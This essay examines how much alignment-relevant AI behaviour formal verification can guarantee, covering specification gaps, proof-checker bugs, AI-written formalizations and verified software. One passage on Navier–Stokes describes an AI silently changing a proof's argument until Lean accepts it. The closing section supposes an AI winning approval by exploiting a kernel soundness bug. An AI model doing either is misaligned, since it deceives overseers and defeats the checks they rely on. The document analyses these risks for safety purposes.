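# How Much of Alignment-Relevant Behavior Can Be Formally Verified

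## What a formal guarantee consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement, with a computer checking every step. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1960s, at first by hand, and engineers now apply it to circuits, communication protocols, cryptographic libraries and the cores of operating systems. It is attractive because a proof covers every input a program could receive, including ones nobody thought of.

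AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, without serious harm. A formal guarantee would be very useful here, because a system that nearly always respects its permissions may still fail in a case that matters, and a hostile user may find that case even if testers did not. But a formal guarantee has several parts, which connect what people want to what a machine does, and one part can be sound while the next is not.

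### From the wish to the running system

A formal guarantee starts with a wish, which someone has in mind or puts into ordinary language. Ordinary language is often ambiguous without anyone noticing. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One programmer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping a single copy of each number. Another returns 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. The request allows both readings, so somebody has to choose one.

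The specification expresses that reading precisely in a formal language, so that a system either satisfies it or does not. A specification can be a program rather than a logical formula. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) points out that a slow but obviously correct program can serve as the specification of a fast one. The proof then shows that the two programs give the same output on every input.

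Proofs concern mathematical objects, so the system needs a mathematical description as well, called its formal model. According to the tutorial for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, verifying hardware or software becomes a form of theorem proving once it has such a description. If a program is written in a language built for verification, its text can nearly serve as the model. Otherwise, someone must translate the program into a formal version. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which language models must repair real Python software and prove the repairs correct, uses adversarial checks to test the translation, because no formal guarantee can establish that the formal version matches the Python code.

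The specification and the model together give a precise claim, which is that this model satisfies this specification. The proof derives the claim from axioms and definitions, in steps small enough that each one follows a fixed rule. A checker then checks the proof. In a proof assistant, the part of the checker that decides whether the proof is valid is a small program called the kernel. Its result doesn't depend on who or what found the proof, which is useful now that AI models produce very large proofs.

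The last part is the running system, which is compiled code on a physical machine that takes its inputs from the world. The kernel's result is about the model, and it applies to the machine only as far as the model describes the machine correctly.

### A sorting program

Suppose the wish is for a program that sorts lists of numbers. Write *x* for an input list and *f*(*x*) for the program's output. A natural first specification is that the output is in ascending order:

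for every list *x*, and all positions *i* < *j* in *f*(*x*), the number at *i* is at most the number at *j*.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) consider a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An output violates the specification only if a larger number comes before a smaller one. An empty list has no numbers, so the condition holds for every *x*, the kernel accepts the proof, and the program is correct in the formal sense. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives a variant in which the program overwrites an array of length *n* with the numbers 1 to *n*, which are in order but unrelated to the input.

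The missing requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Even this takes some care to write down. One could demand that a number be in the output exactly when it is in the input, but F*'s *Case Study*, part of a tutorial for a verification language, warns that this is too weak when elements repeat. The list 2, 2, 1 could come back as 1, 2. A proper rearrangement preserves counts:

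for every list *x* and every number *v*, *v* occurs in *f*(*x*) exactly as often as in *x*.

With this line added, the empty-list program fails. The number 3 occurs once in the input 3, 1, 2 but never in the output, and this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim.

A proof that a sorting program is correct shows how a finite argument can cover infinitely many inputs. The course text *Specifications in Practice* gives such a proof in Lean for insertion sort, which sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and puts the first number back where it belongs. The proof begins with the insertion step, which inserts a number *k* into a sorted list whose first number is *h*. If *k* is at most *h*, it goes in front, and everything behind it is at least as large. If *k* is greater than *h*, then *h* stays in front and the same procedure inserts *k* into the remainder. Everything behind *h*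 is then either *k* or an old member of the list, so it is at least as large as *h*. Either way, the new list is in order and contains the old numbers plus *k*.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The program sorts the empty list correctly. If it sorts every list of length *n* correctly, it also sorts every list of length *n* + 1 correctly, since it sorts the last *n* numbers and then inserts the first. So it sorts lists of every length correctly.

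For any list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both requirements. The requirements do not limit running time or memory, however. If the program sorts customer records by age, they also do not determine the order of customers who are the same age. If the user wanted the largest numbers first, the program returns the wrong order even though the proof is valid.

Mistakes of this kind also occur outside classrooms. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, for finding the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", yet an empty list always satisfies it. An automated test caught the error by altering the known answers to examples and checking whether the specification still accepted them. Similar errors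 occur in larger systems. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites an earlier tool, IronSpec, that found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to pass verification.

### Two gaps and a trusted base

A guarantee can therefore fail in two ways. An implementation gap is a difference between the specification and what the running system does. A specification gap is a difference between the specification and what people wanted, or how the world is. The empty-list program has no implementation gap, because it satisfies the order-only specification, but it has a large specification gap, because people wanted their own list sorted.

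Proof closes the implementation gap, subject to a qualification about trust discussed below, but it leaves the specification gap open. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an example from security software that AI coding agents wrote and verified. A routine in FrodoKEM, a cryptographic scheme, packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted every proof obligation, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the fault.

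Other tools can narrow the specification gap, though not by proof. Amster and colleagues have one AI model translate a specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compare the two English texts. On Dafny programs, this method scored 93%, the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. A single model given the requirement and the specification together scored 84%. The method is useful for screening, but its error rate would be unacceptable in a proof checker. Lahiri argues that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

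A formal guarantee depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For a theorem of pure mathematics, the base can be very small. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as the source code of whichever checker one uses. If the proof is about a Lean program that people will run, the base also includes the compiler, the supporting runtime code and any outside software linked in. Running a program also requires trusting the hardware, so some assumptions about the physical world always remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the base for a verified operating-system core, which includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as described, and attached devices that do not overwrite the system's memory.

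Errors have been found in trusted bases. In 2026 a group of AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the common compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for data under one gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of automatically generated inputs. More than 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. However, the fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every running Lean program relies on, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no specification.

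Kernels can be wrong too. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, that Ramana Kumar had produced with AI assistance and published. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the kernel omitted a check on certain type definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the empty-list program meets the full specification. A week-old copy of an independently written checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. People who rely on proofs can reduce the risk of such errors by running several independent checkers and keeping them current.

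Some people conclude that proof only moves the problem somewhere else. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on AI safety, the maintainer of a popular testing library says he likes formal verification but objects that, after a proof about a model of the world, one must still show that the model matches the world. The seL4 developers' explanation of their assumptions contains a fair reply, which is that trusting their system requires examining a short list of explicit items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This reply is convincing for sorting, since anyone can read two lines of specification. It is weaker for longer specifications, and it fails where nobody knows what the specification should contain.

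### Proof, testing and probability

A test runs the actual program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. It can catch errors in the specification as well as in the program's implementation of it, as the FrodoKEM tests did, and it also exercises the compiler and the hardware. But it covers only the inputs somebody tried.

Statistics can stretch this coverage, at a price. Suppose a program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw *N* inputs independently from the same source. The chance that all *N* tests pass is (1 − *p*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. After a million clean tests, then, one can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. That is a bound on a probability, and it holds only for inputs that arrive in the way the test inputs did. An attacker does not draw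 inputs at random. The overflow in Lean's runtime occurred only for array sizes within 24 of the largest number that 64 bits can hold, so a uniformly random size would trigger it about once in 10^18 attempts. A crafted file of 156 bytes triggers it every time. (The fuzzing experiment took about 19 hours in all. Fuzzing tools favor extreme values for this very reason.)

A proof for all inputs makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. It guarantees that the model has no failures, whoever chooses the inputs. A theorem can also bound the probability of failure, for instance below one in a billion, but it then needs an assumed distribution of inputs, and that assumption becomes part of the trusted base. The difference matters in practice for AI because a model with a failure rate of one in a million will fail about a thousand times in a billion requests, and more often if users look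 for failures.

### Kinds of verification tool

Three families of tools produce such proofs, and they differ mainly in how much a person has to contribute. In an interactive proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, a person or an AI model builds the proof with the software's help, and the kernel checks the result. These assistants can express almost any mathematical statement, but building the proofs is laborious. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers search for proofs automatically, but only for restricted kinds of formulas about things like integers and arrays. Dafny turns a program and its specification into formulas, and an SMT solver looks for values that would break the specification. If no such values can exist, the program passes. A solver may also fail to reach an answer, and it is a large program that can have bugs of its own. Model checking is automatic too, but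 it exhaustively searches the states of a finite model. *Model Checking*, by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, describes how an engineer states a requirement about behavior over time, such as "the system can always be restarted", and the tool either confirms it or, in most cases, returns a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. The main obstacle is the number of states, since ten processes with ten states each can have ten billion combined states.

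### The behaviors in question

Alignment-relevant behavior is conduct that bears on whether an AI does what the people responsible for it intend and avoids serious harm. In ordinary words, people want at least the following from an AI system:

- Staying within permissions: it uses only the files, accounts and money that its operators have opened to it.
- Accepting shutdown: it stops when an authorized person tells it to, and does nothing beforehand to prevent that.
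- Keeping data confidential: what it reads in one person's records does not reach someone with no right to it.
- Reporting honestly: its account of what it did and found is true and does not mislead.
- Making a full effort: it does not secretly hold back on a task it has accepted.
- Not manipulating users: it persuades by reasons and evidence, without exploiting people's weaknesses.
- Avoiding harm: its actions do not injure people or wreck what they depend on, whether at once or through later consequences.

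Each of the seven behaviors now replaces "sort the list" as the requirement to specify. Some seem to be requirements on recorded actions alone (boundary properties), while others depend on what an output means (content properties). The counterpart of the empty list is an AI that never does anything, which opens no forbidden file and leaks no data. For a guarantee, somebody has to write a specification that rules out such empty successes, build a formal model of whatever the specification is about, find a proof, and keep the trusted base small enough to examine. For which of the seven behaviors can anyone supply all four parts?

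## Formalized mathematics: the cost of proofs and what a checked proof leaves open

Mathematics is the easiest place to see how much work a formal proof takes, because some other parts of a guarantee barely matter there. Nobody has to show that a formal model matches a machine to prove a theorem about whole numbers, and the theorem is usually a statement that mathematicians have already written down and debated. Someone still has to translate that statement into a formal language and prove it in complete detail. For half a century, the proof took most of the effort. In 2026 AI systems greatly reduced that effort, and people who check such results now worry mostly about whether the statement was translated correctly.

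### Fifty years of expensive proofs

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer could check it. During the 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting used it to translate a whole textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which constructs the real and complex numbers from the whole numbers. De Bruijn observed that the formal text was longer than the original by a factor that stayed roughly constant as the book went deeper. Mathematicians now call this ratio the de Bruijn factor:

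de Bruijn factor = length of the formal text ÷ length of the informal text it formalizes.

Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, measured how much longer a formal proof is than the informal text it formalizes. He compressed both files first, so that spacing and long names would not distort the comparison, and found ratios around four across several systems. The ratio's constancy matters more than its value, because it means that the length of a formal proof grows only in proportion to the text. If every new layer of mathematics had multiplied the overhead, research-level proofs would have stayed out of reach. Formalization took more labor than the length suggests, though. Wiedijk estimated about a week of work for each page of an undergraduate textbook.

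Because formalization took so much work, people mostly formalized theorems they had a special reason to worry about. The four color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 configurations, and many mathematicians disliked relying on a calculation that no person could follow. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of about 60,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq.

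Gonthier then led a team that spent six years formalizing the odd order theorem. The theorem concerns groups, which are collections of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. According to the theorem, any finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which roughly means that one can break it into commutative pieces. The original 1963 proof fills 255 pages. The formal version, finished in 2012, has about 150,000 lines, including the libraries of more basic algebra that the team had to build first.

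Thomas Hales had a more personal motive, to remove doubt about his own proof. In 1998 he announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof depended on long computations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales started the Flyspeck project in 2003 to produce a formal proof. The project ended in 2014 with several hundred thousand lines of proof and a paper with 22 authors. Checking the numerical inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours.

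The Liquid Tensor Experiment went faster. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for a formal check of a theorem from his joint work with Dustin Clausen, because he suspected few people had gone through the proof in detail. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the hardest part in Lean in about six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. The team could build on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that Lean users had been writing for years. Even with this library, a group of experts needed a year and a half to verify one theorem.

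### Fermat in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap two months later, and Wiles needed a year to repair it. The published proof is 129 pages long, and a formal version must also include the large body of earlier theory it relies on. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize the proof in Lean, which people expected to take years. AI didn't look ready to help even in May 2026, when, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Meta published a paper claiming to formalize 26 mathematics textbooks and the result was full of errors.

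That August, Anthropic had dozens of copies of its AI model Claude work together on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, and they finished in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the final proof has 29,511 theorems, some 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, of which 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The run used about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

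The first attempts had failed because the agents, after some early progress, lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof come from those attempts. The work succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, which organizes a large proof as a graph. Each node is the statement of one theorem, and a link shows that the proof of one theorem uses another. The links can't form a cycle, so no theorem can be used, even indirectly, to prove itself. The agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next, which let many of them work in parallel without each remembering the whole project. The platform also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which made checking faster, and stored a plain English description of every theorem so that agents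 could find and reuse one another's results.

Any agent that tried to prove a false statement in the graph would have wasted its effort, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. They caught several false ones early. Progress was hard to predict, even for the agents doing the work. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients of the proof, and they proved the last part that evening. By November, Quanta reports, Anthropic's researchers could repeat the whole formalization in 30 hours.

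In October, the startup Axiom Math followed with a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Finite groups can be broken into simple groups, much as whole numbers can be factored into primes, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Axiom reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues also describe a problem in a published argument for one important step, which their proof avoids by taking another route.

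These proofs are very long, even for formal proofs. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines and Wiles's has 129 pages, but the Lean version includes the earlier theory that Wiles only cites. The Stacks Project, an open textbook of algebraic geometry, gives a better comparison because it develops its subject from the foundations. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, about 7,500 pages became some 16 million lines, or more than 2,000 lines per page. If a printed page holds about 45 lines, that is nearly fifty lines of Lean for each line of the book. Wiedijk measured compressed files, so his factor of four is not strictly comparable, but the AI-written proofs are clearly much longer relative to their sources. The extra length takes computing time but has little other effect, because nobody has to read the proofs. At Wiedijk's rate of a week per page,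 formalizing the same book would have taken one person about 150 years.

The economics of finding new theorems has also changed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. They count 372 problems, 42% with a complete Lean proof. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% with some Lean code. In the first days after the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen others. Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers contained a sign error and had no Lean code.

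Many formalization experts have mixed feelings about all this. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof nobody builds on is worth little when the theorem was not in doubt. They describe a sphere packing project in which the company Math, Inc. supplied AI-generated code for the main result. The original team found it easier to throw the code away and start again, with AI help, than to clean it up. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value either, although Buzzard had earlier told Anthropic that such code was now robust enough to build on. This objection matters less for a safety guarantee, which needs only a correct proof, unless the guaranteed system keeps changing and somebody has to keep revising the proof.

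### Four questions about a checked result

So many results are now described as checked in Lean that Buzzard wrote a guide to what this means, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially code written by AI: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the theorem as stated, and does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* also quotes the last two.

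Buzzard illustrates the question about statements with this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

The statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. When *a* = 0, any equal *b* and *c* also give a counterexample. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 restores the theorem Wiles proved.

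People eventually notice a mistake of this kind, because they cannot prove a false statement unless the checker is faulty. They may not notice a mistake that makes the statement too weak. Suppose someone mistypes the extra condition and requires *a* to be less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement covers no cases and has a one-line proof. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is true, but no evidence that it is strong enough.

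The risk that the formal statement is wrong is small for Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is one line long, and Anthropic used a program called comparator to confirm that it matches the version in Mathlib, which people had written and checked. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check. Its Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list, so if a faulty definition had put the wrong group on the list, the right one would be missing and the statement would be false. However, the proof would not expose a definition so broad that it lets in groups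 that do not belong, which only reading the definitions would reveal.

Even writing a formal statement can be a large project. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns which geometric features of certain shapes come from algebraic equations. A proposed Lean version needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib does not yet contain several of the concepts it needs. All of those lines are part of the statement, and no kernel can check whether they express what mathematicians mean.

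Other mismatches are easier to see. Buzzard examined the 290 OpenAI results that come with Lean code and found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more; it released the code alongside the papers, apparently before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader who sees the attached code will easily assume that it proves the result in the paper's title.

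The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and concluded that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. They distinguish two tasks, both called autoformalization. The first starts with an informal proof and a statement already in Lean, and it succeeds when Lean accepts any proof of that statement. The second requires a faithful translation of the whole text, including the argument. An AI system can succeed at the first, easier task by changing the argument, without saying so, until Lean accepts it.

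Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes result is correct, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But the Lean code doesn't support the written proof, so people who want to learn from the paper or extend its method can't rely on every step.

Bastounis and colleagues also show, more generally, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is harder than any problem on a standard scale of computational difficulty. The halting problem, deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, is on the lowest unsolvable level of that scale. This worst-case result rules out a single procedure that translates every possible text faithfully, but not translators that are right on nearly all the texts people write. It explains why one cannot expect the certificate of proof to come with a certificate that the translation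 is faithful.

Even compiling the code can be difficult at the present scale. Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from the rest of his system, since unfamiliar AI-written code could in principle delete his files. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He writes that the current way of running external checkers will not scale to such sizes.

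Code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files to show how this happens. All seven build successfully, and five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. One adds that claim as an axiom, and another uses *sorry*, Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which exposes both tricks. A third file switches off the kernel's check, but rechecking the stored proof exposes it.

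Automated checks accepted the remaining faulty files. One proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system with a single number, where all numbers are equal. Another redefines the plus sign so that it adds one too many. A third, which doesn't mention 2 + 2, defines "prime" so that 1 is prime. Each proof is valid for the statement as Lean interprets it. Sonny also ran an independently written checker, which accepted the files too. Only a person who reads the definitions will notice the problem.

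### When the checker is wrong

In 2026, people working with AI models found seven proofs of falsehood (that is, of a contradiction) in Rocq, so Buzzard's question about kernel bugs is less far-fetched than it would have seemed a few years ago. Lean had several similar problems. On July 22 its developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

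The bug behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which became public a few days later, was more serious. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that it could get a false proof past even comparator. When one recursive type contains another, the kernel builds an auxiliary definition. This step dropped parameters that the original definition never used, so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an ill-formed expression. Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did check them, but the outdated copy accepted the particular expression used in the proof. De Moura reports that Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug.

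Lean's developers then searched for more errors. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, using the company's internal models, found several further programming mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of the first batch. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more ways to prove a falsehood, found later. One arose from how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never wrongly reports equality, but it can miss one, so it may confirm that A equals B and that B equals C but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored confirmed pairs in groups and treated all members of a group as equal. Its answer about A and C then depended on what it had compared earlier, and a carefully built input could use that inconsistency to prove a contradiction.

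Another of the three bugs was in Lean's runtime, which counted references to each object in a 32-bit number. An input with enough references could make the count wrap around, so that the kernel kept using memory it had already released. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, gives another example of a fault in the software beneath the kernel rather than in the kernel's rules. Using GPT-5.6 to review code, he found a bug in the function that extracts part of a string, and used it to make Lean show checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long.

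Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers help much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written days after the Collatz episode, he says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that had got through a proof assistant's kernel. He blames Lean's design, which puts complicated machinery for recursive types into the kernel. Isabelle and the related HOL systems assume only a few simple principles and derive that machinery from them. This is tedious for the developers, but Paulson is right that a smaller kernel has fewer places for bugs. However, evidence against his doubt about independent checkers came two days later, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes Selsam's model found.

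Still, separately written programs can share an error. Nanoda accepted one of the three later false proofs. In the Collatz case, another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate the chance that two checkers both fail by multiplying their failure rates, particularly if an AI system is searching for an input that both wrongly accept.

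A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. In October 2026 Lean began shipping with four extra kernels, one of which, con-leche, comes with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that for any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts, one can assign sets to the definitions so that every theorem is true. No such assignment makes a contradiction true, so con-leche never accepts a contradiction as a theorem. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

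The consistency proof itself relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that a certain version of set theory is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To guard against them, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A compiler error would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in two unrelated compilers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to find out quickly whether an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was valid.

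Less than three months after the same-day fix for the Collatz bug, users could run a verified kernel with a single command. A mathematician who worries about an old proof can check it again with the corrected software. None of these tools would have flagged Sonny's redefined plus sign, because they check whether a proof establishes its formal statement, and Sonny's proof did.

### What carries over to AI behavior

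If somebody can write down a precise requirement on an AI system and a formal model of that system, the length of the proof is no longer the barrier it was for Gonthier and Hales. AI systems found the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of OpenAI's October results, so they do not depend on having a human argument to follow, as they had for Fermat and the classification. This matters for newly written software, because claims about it have no mathematical literature behind them. Whether proofs about programs have become easier to produce to the same degree depends on how programs differ from mathematics.

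Kernel bugs also matter for verifying AI systems. An AI system might one day supply the proof that its own code or conduct is safe, and it could win approval by exploiting a bug in the checker instead of giving a valid argument. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being asked to. However, Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." Rechecking proofs also offers less protection outside mathematics, because an AI system deployed on the strength of a false proof can act before anyone finds the error, whereas a false theorem does no damage while it waits for correction.

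Agreement about what a statement should say does not carry over from mathematics to alignment. Mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's Last Theorem says centuries before anyone wrote it in Lean, so an expert can see at once that the version that admits zero is wrong. Even the 10,000 lines for the Hodge conjecture can be checked, because specialists share definitions of the concepts involved and can compare the code with them. Attempts at proof then test the statement further, since a false one resists every attempt. But there is no agreed definition of honest reporting, or of manipulating users, with which to compare a formal version. Someone could write a definition in Lean within hours, and an AI system might well prove something about it the same day, but nobody could confirm that the definition was the right one.

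## Verified software: what it cost and what AI has changed

A program is usually harder to specify than a theorem but much easier to specify than honest reporting. The published standard for an encryption algorithm determines what a correct implementation must compute, and the definition of a programming language largely determines what a compiler must do. But unlike a theorem, a program runs on a machine that someone has to model, and its developers keep changing it after the proof is complete. For decades this made verification so expensive that people used it only for a few small, critical systems. In 2026 AI systems proved properties of more than a hundred existing libraries within weeks, though most of these proofs showed only that the library does not crash.

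### Three systems that people verified by hand

A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, controls which programs may communicate, and leaves other jobs, such as storing files, to programs that run on top of it. A fault in the microkernel can undermine all of those programs. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein finished a proof for a microkernel called seL4. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C, all but the start-up code.

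The team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code only ever behaves as an abstract specification allows. The specification describes the kernel as something that moves from one abstract state to another, without details such as memory addresses. The C code moves between concrete states, which do include them. A relation *R* links each concrete state to the abstract states it can stand for, and the main work is to prove the following for every kernel operation:

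if *a* R *c*, and the code can go from *c* to *c*′, then the specification can go from *a* to some *a*′ with *a*′ R *c*′.

If the two start in corresponding states, one can apply this step again and again, so every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows. It follows that the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation, because no run of the specification does. (In practice the team placed a third description between the two and did the proof in two stages.)

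The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. It also describes a proof that the kernel enforces access control, which shows that a program running on seL4 cannot change memory without permission. This is close to staying within permissions, one of the seven behaviors people want from an AI system.

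CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria wrote and verified in Rocq, removes a different risk. Compilers rearrange programs to make them faster, and an error in this step can introduce a bug even when the source code is correct. Under the CompCert theorem, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source program allows, provided the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined. The specification therefore consists of definitions of what C and assembly programs mean. Researchers later tested many C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. seL4 quotes their finding that CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no wrong-code errors, after six years of processor time spent testing it.

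Microsoft Research, Inria and several universities started Project Everest in 2016 to work on the software behind secure web connections. The project's researchers wrote cryptographic code in F* and translated it automatically into C. They proved that the code computes what the published standard requires and never accesses memory it shouldn't. They also proved that the order of its steps does not depend on secret keys, because an attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring how long a computation takes. Firefox and Python use code from the project.

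### Where the effort went

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a day of labor. CompCert needed only eight lines of proof for each line of the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Members of the seL4 group once estimated that verified high-assurance software cost $200 to $400 per line. At that price, a program of a million lines would cost at least $200 million.

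The seL4 team spent about four person-months writing the abstract specification, compared with 20 person-years on the proof. Nine of those person-years went into general tools and libraries, which a later project could reuse, and eleven into seL4 itself. Running the checker took only hours of computer time.

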